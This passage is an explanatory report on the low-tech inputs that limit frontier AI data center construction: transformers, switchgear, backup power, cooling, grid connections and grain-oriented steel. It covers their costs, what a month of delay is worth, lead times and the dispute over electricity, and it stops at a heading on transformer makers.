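# Low-tech bottlenecks in building frontier AI data centers

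## What a data center needs besides AI chips

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies build frontier AI data centers, which are sites of hundreds of megawatts or more, to train or run the most capable AI models. The largest single expense is the AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which a few factories make using the most advanced manufacturing processes. But the chips cannot run without transformers, breakers, batteries, pumps, chillers and many cheap components of old design. Some of these take longer to get than the building takes to construct, in which case they, not the chips, determine when the site can open. They therefore matter to forecasts of AI progress and to proposals for governing AI, since a country that controls a scarce input may have some influence over the sites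 that need it.

### How big the sites are

The usual measure of a data center's size is its electrical power. A watt is a rate of energy use, a megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. A one-gigawatt site draws enough electricity for around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and company statements.

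A data center's power is sometimes reported as IT power, which covers only the computers, and sometimes as facility power, which also includes cooling, electrical losses and lighting. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that at full load, each gigawatt of IT power requires 1.2 GW of facility power at the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 GW elsewhere.

Transformers come in another unit, the megavolt-ampere (MVA). In an alternating-current circuit, voltage times current gives the apparent power, in volt-amperes. Part of the current can be out of step with the voltage, and that part carries energy back and forth without delivering any. The share that does deliver energy is the power factor:

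real power (MW) = apparent power (MVA) × power factor

All the current in a transformer heats its windings, including the part that does no useful work, so manufacturers rate transformers by apparent power, measured in MVA. At a power factor of 0.95, a site drawing 1,200 to 1,400 MW needs about 1,260 to 1,470 MVA of transformer capacity.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and the rest. The figure is therefore the power needed to run all those chips at once, not measured use, and it includes chips still in warehouses.

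The ranking of the largest AI data centers changes quickly. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis first, with 1,246 MW of IT power. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, had 1,037 MW, and the site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, had 824 MW. Only weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 MW. About four in five of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The 99 sites on the November list total 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, and Epoch AI thinks its database covers a little under half of the world's AI computing capacity.

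In September 2026 Axel Campos and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing about 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months according to Epoch AI, because newer chips do more work per watt. The need for transformers and chillers grows with IT power, which is slower than the growth in computing capacity but still much faster than the industries that make them are used to.

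Two years is a short period from which to infer a trend. If the power capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months after Colossus 2, it would reach 2.5 GW in the fall of 2027 and more than 4 GW by mid-2028. The largest project Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, is expected to reach only 2.26 GW in the second quarter of 2028, so growth will slow unless a company enlarges its plans soon. Total demand can still keep rising, since companies can build more sites instead of bigger ones. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that US AI data centers could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if current growth holds, compared with an average of 120 GW for all of US industry in 2025.

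### From the transmission line to the chip

Power is voltage times current, and the loss in a wire rises with the square of the current. Grids therefore carry electricity over long distances at very high voltage and low current, but a chip needs very low voltage and very high current. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes everything between the grid and the chip as a cascade in which voltage falls and current rises at each stage.

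A transmission line, typically at more than 100,000 volts, ends at the site's substation. There, a large power transformer lowers the voltage to tens of thousands of volts. The transformer is custom-built, often weighs hundreds of tons, and consists of copper windings around a steel core in a tank of oil. Alternating current in one winding creates a changing magnetic field in the core, which induces a voltage in the other winding. The ratio of turns between the two windings sets the ratio of their voltages.

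Cables carry power from the substation across the campus through switchgear, which consists of the breakers, switches and fuses that control and protect circuits. When a cable shorts, a breaker opens in a fraction of a second and cuts off only that circuit, so the other buildings keep running. Switchgear also lets crews disconnect equipment to work on it safely. Smaller transformers beside each building lower the voltage again, to around 480 volts in the US.

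The next stage is backup power. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) is a bank of batteries with converters that takes over at once when the incoming power fails and carries the load until backup generators, usually diesel, start. Plans for one of the sites Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 of these generators, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. However, Epoch AI is finding more of the largest AI sites with much less backup than their peak load. Some sites also have on-site power, which lets them run without the grid or before the grid connection is ready. At Abilene, a 200 MW substation could feed the first two buildings, and Epoch AI also spotted gas turbines next to them in satellite images.

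Inside the building, the electricity reaches the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Converters turn alternating current into direct current, conventionally at 48 volts. More converters on each server tray lower the voltage to about 12 volts, and regulators beside the processor lower it to about one. A chip that draws a kilowatt at one volt takes a thousand amperes, several times what an American house can draw. Many of the parts that control these last steps are legacy chips, made with older processes, usually 28 nanometers or larger.

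Power distribution is under strain at the rack. One of Nvidia's current racks holds 72 GPUs and uses over 100 kilowatts in a cabinet a little over two meters tall, compared with about 10 kilowatts per rack in an ordinary data center. Designers now expect one-megawatt racks. At 48 volts, such a rack would need about 20,000 amperes, more than any practical metal bar inside it could carry, so the industry is moving to 800-volt direct current. Song and colleagues cite Nvidia's report that this takes 45 percent less copper than distribution at 415 volts of alternating current. They also expect solid-state transformers, which use high-frequency electronics and a much smaller core than conventional transformers, to replace some of the smaller transformers on site. The ones they describe take in medium voltage, so the large power transformer at the substation is still needed.

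When a site draws 1,000 MW at full load, about 410 MW reaches the GPUs, based on the overhead factors Epoch AI uses for Nvidia's systems. Another 217 MW runs the other parts of the servers, such as ordinary processors and memory, and 88 MW runs network switches and other computing equipment. Cooling, conversion losses and lighting take the remaining 285 MW or so.

### From the chip to the outdoors

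Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 analysis from the International Energy Agency, compares the heat each rack will soon give off to that of 30 household gas boilers. Blowing air over the chips, the standard method for decades, cannot remove heat at that density.

A metal plate sits on each processor, and liquid coolant flows through channels in the plate to absorb the heat. The warm coolant then goes to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger, where it passes the heat to a separate loop of water. Fans still blow air across parts that have no plate, and coils carrying cold water then cool that air, so the heat from both the coolant and the air usually ends up in the building's water.

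The water carries the heat out of the computer hall to large machines on the roof or alongside the building. One common arrangement pairs a chiller, essentially a giant refrigerator, with a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries away the heat. Another uses an air-cooled chiller, whose fans pull outside air across hot coils. This evaporates no water but generally needs more electricity. AI workloads can jump within a second, but water loops respond slowly, and Song and colleagues warn that the delay can limit how hard operators can run the chips.

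A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI estimates from the fans that the towers can remove 210 MW of heat, and a permit document for the building gives almost exactly the same capacity. At 30 MW per tower, a site with one gigawatt of computers would need between 33 and 47 towers, depending on how much heat its other equipment adds.

### What one gigawatt costs

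Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for the facility, land and utility works. Two other sources give figures close to that $12 billion. Song and colleagues list construction costs of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt in Virginia, Atlanta and Dallas, or $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. The chief executive of Crusoe, the company building the Abilene site, said in an article carried by EnergyNow (2025) that it expected to spend about $12 billion there, excluding chips. Abilene's planned 1.2 GW includes power for cooling and losses, so its cost per gigawatt of IT power is somewhat higher than the $10 billion those two numbers imply.

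The best item-by-item cost breakdown comes from the brokerage Bernstein, which estimated the cost at $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The cost shares below are Bernstein's. The amounts are rough calculations for one gigawatt of IT power, and the generator count assumes that diesel units of 3 MW, a common size, cover the full load.

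| Item | Rough amount | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 3,600 to 5,900 racks, depending on the generation | 39% |
| Networking | Switches, cables and connectors for all racks | 13% |
| Generators and turbines | 400 to 470 diesel units | 6% |
| Transformers | Seven or eight of 200 MVA at the substation before spares, plus many smaller ones | 5% |
| Uninterruptible power supplies | Batteries to carry at least the computers until generators start | 4% |
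| Cooling | 33 to 47 large cooling towers with their chillers, or rows of air-cooled chillers | 4% |

The mechanical and electrical equipment is cheap item by item, but together it makes up nearly a third of Bernstein's total. Newer chips raise the total cost without changing that share much. Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That includes as many as 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or some $32 billion.

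Capital cost also understates the chips' share of spending, because servers wear out or become outdated within a few years, while a substation lasts for decades. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost, including financing, at 24 percent of the purchase price for servers and 13 percent for facilities. At the facilities rate, Bernstein's 5 percent for transformers, about $1.75 billion, comes to about $230 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that the entire site costs $8.5 billion a year, including electricity and staff, so doubling the price of transformers would raise the yearly cost by less than 3 percent.

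### Which inputs count as low-tech

A low-tech input is something a data center needs that manufacturers make with mature technology. Transformers, for example, date from the 1880s, and firms in many countries know how to build them. Fast memory and network switches can also run short, but they are not low-tech because they depend on advanced chip factories, much as GPUs do. Gas turbines are a borderline case because the principle is old, but only a few firms can cast the blades for the largest turbines.

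The makers of low-tech inputs also have many customers besides AI companies. Utilities buy transformers and switchgear to replace aging equipment and repair storm damage. Factories, power plants and housing developments need them too. *Solving the Gridlock*, by the US energy research group RMI, attributes a rise of about 75 percent in power transformer prices since 2019 to this combined demand. AI companies have to compete with these other buyers, but they can bid unusually high because the price of a transformer matters so little to them.

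This equipment is still hard to get. US utilities order transformers to their own specifications, and RMI counts more than 80,000 types, which keeps factories from mass-producing one standard model. A buyer of a large transformer may wait up to four years. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) treats weak supply chains for electrical equipment as a threat to the US grid's ability to meet AI demand by 2030.

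The inputs most likely to delay a site fall into five groups. The first is transformers and switchgear, whose manufacturers have long order backlogs. The second is the grid connection, which requires equipment as well as interconnection, the studies, approvals and construction needed before a site may draw power from the grid. On-site power is the main way around the wait. The third is cooling equipment, which comes in several designs that can substitute for one another. The fourth is legacy chips, which cost very little each but include the power controllers that a server needs to run. The fifth is specialty materials used to make the other products. Transformer cores, for instance, need a special electrical steel, and the United States has only two commercial suppliers of it.

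## When a scarce input counts as a bottleneck

A site needs all of these inputs, but at any given time most of them are not delaying it. An input is a bottleneck if getting it a month earlier, with everything else unchanged, would let the site open sooner. Other inputs may be expensive, slow to arrive or constantly in the news, but having more of them would not bring the opening forward. Two inputs can also delay a site equally, in which case it opens sooner only if both arrive earlier.

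### The critical path and the shadow price

Project planners look for the bottleneck by listing every task, how long it takes and which tasks must come before it. The longest chain of dependent tasks is the critical path, and its length is the shortest time the project can take. Every other task has some float, which is the time it can slip without delaying the project.

Suppose a builder starts four things at once. The building takes 18 months, the chillers 12, the grid connection 27 and the transformers 30. Installation and testing then take two more months.

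opening date = max(18, 12, 27, 30) + 2 = 32 months

The transformers are the bottleneck here, and the chillers have 18 months of float. But if the manufacturer delivers the transformers six months early, the site opens only three months earlier, in month 29, because the builder is then waiting for the grid. A long lead time doesn't delay a builder who orders early enough. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, now order transformers and switchgear well before construction begins, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

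The same analysis covers a site where relieving one constraint did not help because another remained. Oracle's Project Jupiter campus in New Mexico was to run on gas turbines, which had trouble getting air permits. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which emit much less. But fuel cells also need gas, and the pipeline that would supply it had not been approved. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029. Bryant (2026) reports in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* that Oracle has told investors the project is on track.

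The shadow price is what one more unit of a limiting input, or one month less of waiting for it, is worth to the builder. For waiting time it is a derivative:

shadow price of a month's wait for input i = −∂V/∂Lᵢ

V is the value of the project to the builder, and Lᵢ is the wait for input i. In the example, the shadow price of the transformer wait is the value of opening a month earlier for each of the first three months saved, and zero after that. The shadow price of the chiller wait is zero throughout. An input's market price is a poor guide to its shadow price. AI chips are the most expensive input on the site, but a builder who can get them by the day the hall is ready gains nothing from having them sooner.

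### Why a cheap input can stop a costly project

When an input runs short, builders may be able to use less of it or replace it with something else. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can do this. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which builders use two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. At σ = 0.5, if transformers become 10 percent more expensive relative to everything else, builders use about 5 percent fewer of them relative to everything else.

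Economists often describe production with a function in which this elasticity is constant:

Y = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is the capacity the builder completes, as a share of the plan. Each x is the amount of one input on hand, as a share of what the plan requires, and the weights a₁, a₂, … add up to 1. If the plan was the cheapest way to build the site, each weight equals that input's share of the cost. Transformers account for 5 percent in Bernstein's cost breakdown. Suppose only half the planned transformers arrive and everything else arrives in full.

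| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Share of planned capacity completed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0 | 50% |

The first row uses the function's limit as σ approaches 1, in which each input enters as a power equal to its weight. The last row is the limit as σ approaches 0, where the function becomes

Y = min(x₁, x₂, …)

When inputs must be used in fixed proportions, having half the planned transformers means only half the site can run, whether transformers make up 5 percent of the cost or 50. If they make up 5 percent, restoring 1 percent of the planned transformers would cost 0.05 percent of the budget at ordinary prices and bring another 1 percent of the site into use. The smaller the missing input's share of the budget, the less it costs to bring each additional percent of the site into use.

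Electrical equipment is close to this case once construction is under way. Batteries, transformers and circuit breakers together are less than 10 percent of the cost of a data center, but Andrew Likens of Crusoe told Bloomberg that one late piece holds up the whole project, as Futurism reports. One late part can also hold up a transformer. In many large transformers, the device that adjusts the voltage needs special bushings, which are insulated fittings that carry a conductor through a wall. Knuhtsen and colleagues report quoted waits of three to five years for one supplier's bushings, and the manufacturer cannot deliver the transformer without them.

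Elasticity increases with the time a builder has to adjust. A builder whose transformer doesn't arrive next month has few options, while one still choosing a location can design the site around available equipment.

### What a month of delay is worth

The most detailed public estimate of the cost of delay comes from a financial model by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models twelve years of revenue, operating costs and taxes for a hypothetical 100 MW AI data center in the United States, and values it at about $10 billion over that period. A three-month delay reduces that value by $178 million, and a one-year delay by about $550 million.

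Each month of delay would lose around $50 million or $60 million, well below the nearly $200 million a month that the site would bring in at full capacity. The loss is smaller because a delay mostly postpones revenue. Builders also tend to take delivery of the chips, the largest expense, near the end of construction, so not all the capital sits idle during a delay.

Multiplying by ten gives a rough figure for a one-gigawatt site: about $590 million a month for a three-month delay and $460 million a month for a full year. Three months of delay, at $1.78 billion, therefore costs about as much as every transformer on the site, or $1.75 billion on Bernstein's figures. The most a builder should pay is

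ordinary price + months saved × value of a month

A builder could rationally pay double to get all the transformers three months sooner. It could pay $7.25 billion, a little over four times the ordinary price of $1.75 billion, to avoid a one-year wait. Only part of the $1.75 billion goes to the large power transformers at the substation, so if those alone were late, the builder could accept an even higher markup on them.

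The calculation assumes that every month saved is on the critical path, so the builder in the earlier example should count only three of the six months. It also assumes that a late input delays the whole site. If one of eight substation transformers is late, the builder can energize the rest of the site, and the loss falls to between $57 million and $74 million a month. The Carnegie researchers call their conclusions tentative because they had to assume rental prices for AI computing years from now. A company that trains its own models may value a month saved more than a landlord does, because earlier capacity also helps it develop the next model.

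Paying extra mostly buys an earlier place in the queue. Knuhtsen and colleagues have heard that suppliers of on-site power systems now routinely ask for 10 to 15 percent up front to hold a slot. This can remove the bottleneck for one builder, but another buyer then waits longer, and the industry gets no more equipment until factories expand. An industry-wide bottleneck can therefore last for years while barely delaying the richest companies.

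### How many projects are late

A shortage of low-tech inputs could clearly stop a large site, but evidence that this happens is harder to interpret. The most widely repeated figure comes from the research firm Sightline Climate. Its February 2026 report, *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), forecast that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due in 2026 would not come online by the end of the year. Sightline tracked 777 projects of more than 50 MW announced since January 2024 (Latitude Media, 2026). Of these, 140 were due in 2026, with at least 16 GW between them, but Sightline found only 5 GW under construction. These figures are worldwide, although most of the construction was in the United States. In 2025, 26 percent of 110 projects were late. Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations.

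A large data center usually takes more than a year to build, so if construction had not started on 11 of the 16 GW by February, 69 percent of the capacity would not be finished that year. That is worse than the forecast, presumably because Sightline allowed for construction it had not detected. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported an outlook from another firm, Currence, but it has the same 777 projects, 16 GW and 5 GW, so it is not independent confirmation.

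Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the claim that half of US capacity is late or canceled. They find from satellite images that the two largest hyperscalers alone have more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. They also argue that most of the supposedly late projects were never realistic, because developers announce sites before they have financing, a grid agreement or any equipment on order. SemiAnalysis does not expect such sites before 2028. Its forecast for hyperscalers' own North American data centers at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent in six months. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, so it benefits if free ones are wrong. But its objection to using announced capacity as the denominator is sound, because the resulting share reflects developers' optimism as much as equipment scarcity.

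Goldman Sachs's view is closer to Sightline's. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the bank predicted only 50 to 60 percent of planned data center capacity will come online. The American Public Power Association reports that in May the bank had counted 13.6 GW of US additions scheduled for 2026, compared with 8.5 GW completed in 2025. If only 50 to 60 percent of those additions came online, 2026 would bring 6.8 to 8.2 GW, less than the year before. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's finding that deliveries are accelerating, so the prediction is more plausible for later projects than for those due this year.

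### What the delays are due to

Sightline blames power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs directly linked local opposition to 76 of 86 projects canceled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026. That leaves ten for all other causes, including late equipment. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition, counted at least 75 delayed or canceled projects, worth more than $130 billion, in the first quarter alone (Fortune, 2026). The two counts must use different definitions of a delay or include different projects.

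Outside counts probably understate the role of equipment, because a late circuit breaker usually leaves no public record like the hearings and votes that opposition produces. Opponents also tend to stop projects before the developer has ordered anything, so these cancellations free up few transformers for others.

Delays at more advanced projects are more informative. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius a first 50 MW in four months. Late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months, according to an executive in charge. The shell then went up quickly, but in mid-December 2025 satellite images showed crews still installing chillers for half of the building. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the full 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, which is still fast for the industry. Equipment delayed this site by months, not years, and some of the delay came from a schedule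 that left no room for ordinary problems.

Political limits have also grown since June, when SemiAnalysis dismissed moratoriums in its rebuttal because they covered places with few or no data centers. By August there was a moratorium in Texas, and the research firm BloombergNEF said it put 20 percent of the US pipeline at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*).

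### The dispute over electricity

Supplying more electricity largely takes transformers, switchgear and turbines, so whether electricity limits AI matters for these low-tech inputs. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls electricity the tightest constraint on US computing capacity. In a December 2025 newsletter titled "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?", Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued instead that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Their argument requires three premises to be true.

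One well-supported premise is that AI companies can pay much more for power than they do now. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, electricity generally costs a US AI data center less than 10 percent of its revenue. They estimate that doubling the price of electricity would cost a 100 MW site $441 million over its life, which is less than a one-year delay would cost. CSIS agrees that speed matters far more than price. It cites xAI, which rented truck-mounted gas generators for its Memphis site because the grid connection would have taken too long, even though the generators cost much more per unit of power.

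Another premise is that the existing grid has spare capacity. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of the system is idle the rest of the time. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a Duke University study found that roughly 100 GW of new demand could connect without new power plants or lines if the new users cut their consumption during the tightest hours. CSIS, by contrast, finds effectively no spare capacity nationwide. Rated US generating capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but much of the growth was wind and solar, which grid operators cannot count on when demand peaks. PJM, the largest US grid, credits a solar farm with 13 percent of its rated output and a coal plant with 84 percent. On that basis, US capacity has stagnated or even fallen.

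Both findings can be true, because the CSIS figure covers power available at peak demand and the Duke study's covers the other hours. The disagreement is about whether data centers will agree to cut their power use or run on batteries and generators during the few peak hours, and whether utilities will connect them sooner if they do.

The remaining premise, that new supply can arrive in time, is the weakest. In 2025, turbine makers' order books already stretched past 2028, and CSIS concluded that a gas plant ordered then was unlikely to run before 2030. A high bid can win a turbine from another buyer, but it does not quickly increase the total supply. According to *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* (Wilden, 2026), Bank of America analysts expect data center demand to exceed utilities' planned capacity additions by more than 100 GW through 2030. They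 expect on-site gas generation and batteries to fill more of the gap.

By late 2026 the evidence for the industry as a whole favored CSIS's view. Bryant reports that Morgan Stanley expects US developers to have about a third less electricity through 2028 than they would need to run all the chips it expects to be sold. Epoch AI's view has held up better for the largest AI sites, since the record for power at a single site has kept doubling every ten months. The companies behind those sites can outbid almost anyone, so the shortage mostly affects others. Sightline found the longest delays among smaller and newer developers, and BloombergNEF says first-time builders account for almost half of the US pipeline by capacity.

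### Chips, memory and finance

Low-tech inputs limit the buildout only if nothing else limits it more. Advanced chips are the obvious input that might. Besides the processor, an AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory, which three companies make, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory closely enough for data to move quickly between them. A shortage of either memory or packaging can delay chips even when their processors are finished.

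Morgan Stanley's analysts nevertheless say that manufacturers are making more chips than there are places to put them. Both kinds of limit can matter at once, because memory and packaging limit how many new chips are made each year, while power and equipment limit how many can be switched on. The two limits also tend to stay roughly close to each other, because builders avoid buying chips they cannot run. Amazon typically buys its servers only a few months before a data center opens, according to Bryant. If the limits are that close, easing one brings only a small gain before the other becomes the constraint, as with the transformers and the grid connection in the earlier example.

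Chips can also substitute for power to some extent. BloombergNEF points out that a company waiting for a new site could replace the old chips at an existing one with Nvidia's latest, which do much more computing per watt. The same building, substation and cooling then support more computing without a new transformer. The elasticity of substitution between chips and electrical equipment is therefore above zero across a company's fleet, even where it is close to zero at a half-built site. But this takes more chips and more money.

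Money may be getting scarcer. Goldman Sachs projects that hyperscalers will issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, over 60 percent more than its estimate for 2026, and that debt will fund about 35 percent of their capital spending, according to Mills. Other companies raise even more of the credit behind the AI buildout and are less able to absorb the losses if a data center opens late. Nscale, a London startup, has a $44.6 billion computing contract with Anthropic that gives it only limited relief for supply-chain delays. If Nscale misses its delivery dates, Anthropic may be able to leave the contract without liability, as Bryant notes. A late transformer can therefore cause a financing problem. Conversely, if lenders pull back, builders will order less equipment, and the wait for transformers will shorten before any factory has expanded.

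## Lead times and shortages: power transformers

US buyers commonly wait two to four years for a large power transformer. A factory can design and build one in about a year, and the rest of the wait is time in the queue. Because the wait depends on the number of earlier orders as well as the factory's speed, a long wait does not by itself prove that the world makes too few transformers.

### How a factory builds one

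The biggest power transformers are the size of a two-story house and weigh up to 400 tons, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). The buyer specifies the voltages, the capacity, the acceptable energy losses and the largest dimensions that will fit along the route to the site. Engineers then design the transformer, and the buyer approves the drawings. Design and approval can take months, though a repeat order skips most of this work.

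Workers build the core from thousands of sheets of special steel, each about a quarter of a millimeter thick. The thin sheets limit the currents that the changing magnetic field creates in the steel, which would overheat a solid block. Other workers wind paper-wrapped copper conductor around large cylinders. They still do much of this by hand, because one loose turn or torn strip of paper can cause a short circuit years later. A crane then lowers the finished windings over the legs of the core.

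By this point the paper and pressboard insulation has absorbed water from the air, which weakens it. The assembly dries in a vacuum oven for several days or more, until water makes up less than about half a percent of the insulation's weight. The crew then seals it in a steel tank and adds oil under vacuum so that no air bubbles remain. In the test hall, engineers measure losses and heating and apply a simulated lightning pulse to the windings, which can exceed a million volts. If the insulation fails, the crew has to dismantle the transformer, and the repair can take months.

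Before shipping a transformer, a crew drains the oil and removes the radiators and bushings. The heaviest units travel by barge or on rail cars with dozens of axles, then by slow truck on roads where the authorities have approved the load. Another crew then spends weeks reassembling the transformer on site, refilling it and testing it again.

Manufacturers can speed up some of this work by automating the cutting of steel, adding shifts or buying more winding machines, but new winders need long training. Drying is harder to speed up because water moves slowly through thick insulation and too much heat damages the paper. Testing also limits output because a factory may have only one hall that can handle the highest voltages, so one failed unit can delay those behind it. Adding ovens and test halls usually requires a new building.

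### The steel in the core

The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, which is iron with about 3 percent silicon. Mills roll and heat it repeatedly until its crystals line up in the direction of rolling. The steel then magnetizes easily in that direction and wastes less energy as the field reverses, which happens 120 times a second on the US grid. An ordinary steel mill cannot switch to this product without special equipment and years of practice.

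The main makers of grain-oriented electrical steel, which is used in transformer cores, include Nippon Steel and JFE in Japan, POSCO in South Korea, Baowu in China, Thyssenkrupp in Europe and Cleveland-Cliffs in the United States. Only one US mill, a Cleveland-Cliffs plant in Pennsylvania, makes it. The other US supplier of transformer-core material, Metglas, makes amorphous metal, which manufacturers use mostly in the small distribution transformers that serve streets and individual buildings.

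*America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain* (Alimento, 2026) calls this steel one of the main bottlenecks in making transformers. The mills are already at capacity, according to *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026), so a transformer factory that adds winders and ovens must also find a mill that will sell it more steel.

### What a lead time measures

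Lead time is the time from placing a firm order to delivery. If a factory fills orders in turn and its output stays the same, then

lead time = orders in the backlog ÷ orders completed per year

Little's law, a basic result about queues, implies that a transformer plant's lead time equals its order backlog divided by its annual output. A plant that ships 100 transformers a year and has 246 on order will quote a lead time of 2.46 years (246 ÷ 100), or about 128 weeks.

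The backlog can increase without anyone needing more transformers. Suppose the plant's customers, who need 100 units a year, all decide to order six months earlier than they used to. The backlog rises by 50 to 296, and the lead time rises to 154 weeks, an increase equal to the six months each customer hoped to gain. *Mind the gap*, by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, describes this pattern in the US market, where waits of two to three years led developers to order ever further ahead.

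Duplicate orders have a similar effect. Suppose there are two such plants, and 40 customers of each also book a slot at the other in case it delivers sooner. Both backlogs rise to 286 and both lead times to 149 weeks. When the customers cancel their duplicate orders, the lead times drop back to 128 weeks, although neither plant is working any faster.

Speculative reservations and double-ordering are both common enough to distort the figures. An engineer at the construction firm Burns & McDonnell told Reuters' *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026) that developers sometimes buy production slots without a specific project. In The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*, analysts warn that double-ordering may have inflated part of the backlog. Reservations also make manufacturers more willing to build factories, because the output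 is already sold.

### How long buyers wait

The most frequently quoted lead times are 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's output to transmission voltage. Both come from a Wood Mackenzie survey of the second quarter of 2025. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) shows that the 128-week figure was already down ten weeks from the previous quarter. A year later, The Next Web still gave 128 weeks as the current US average. Lead times had already risen from around 50 weeks in 2021 to an average of 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*.

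Newer figures suggest that the average has barely changed since. US lead times for large units were more than 30 months, or 130 weeks, in March 2026, according to the head of Hitachi Energy's North American business in Nikkei Asia's *US energy demand surges on data centers, factories, renewables and EV charging* (2026). In November the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) gave an average of 2.5 years. Some waits are much longer, and Alimento reports that some utilities order five years in advance.

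Larger transformers have longer lead times. In May 2026 the research firm Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) put lead times at more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 months for the largest. Rystad sets the threshold for the largest units at 100 MVA and finds that lead times have largely stopped growing, according to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*. A data center builder who is still designing the substation could therefore shorten the wait by using smaller units. A one-gigawatt site needs 1,260 to 1,470 MVA, which could come from 13 to 15 units of 100 MVA instead of seven or eight of 200 MVA. The site would then need more land and more high-voltage circuit breakers, which themselves take two to three years to arrive in Europe and North America.

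Other switchgear arrives sooner. Wood Mackenzie put the average lead time for switchgear at 44 weeks in mid-2025, and Rystad puts the range for standard medium-voltage systems at 24 to 32 weeks in 2026. These figures cover different products, so the lower one doesn't necessarily mean that waits have fallen. The Next Web reports that some suppliers have sold nearly all their output through 2028, so the wait depends heavily on the supplier.

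### Prices

US prices have risen 77 percent since 2019 for power transformers and 45 percent for generator step-up units, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in *Transformers in 2026*, an article in the trade magazine POWER. RMI's estimate for power transformers is similar. Prices rose 50 percent for medium-voltage switchgear and 47 percent for circuit breakers after 2021. Higher steel and copper prices explain only part of these increases. Wood Mackenzie found in *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* that manufacturers' margins on power transformers had quadrupled. Price growth has since slowed, with Rystad's indices for transformers and switchgear rising only 1 to 3 percent during 2025.

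Recent European orders for transformers of 50 to 100 MVA cost $30,000 to $35,000 per MVA, according to Power Peak Digest. At that price, the substation transformers for a one-gigawatt site would cost $38 million to $51 million. Either most of the $1.75 billion for transformers in Bernstein's breakdown must therefore go to other units, or Bernstein assumed much higher prices. Transformers for American sites can cost more. In November 2025 the South Korean maker LS Electric announced a $312 million contract for 525-kilovolt transformers to serve one large data center in the southeastern United States.

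In the Carnegie researchers' model, a three-month delay would cost a one-gigawatt site $590 million a month. Even $312 million is only a little over half of one month's cost, so an AI developer can justify a much higher bid than a utility, which has to defend its spending to regulators.

### Who makes them

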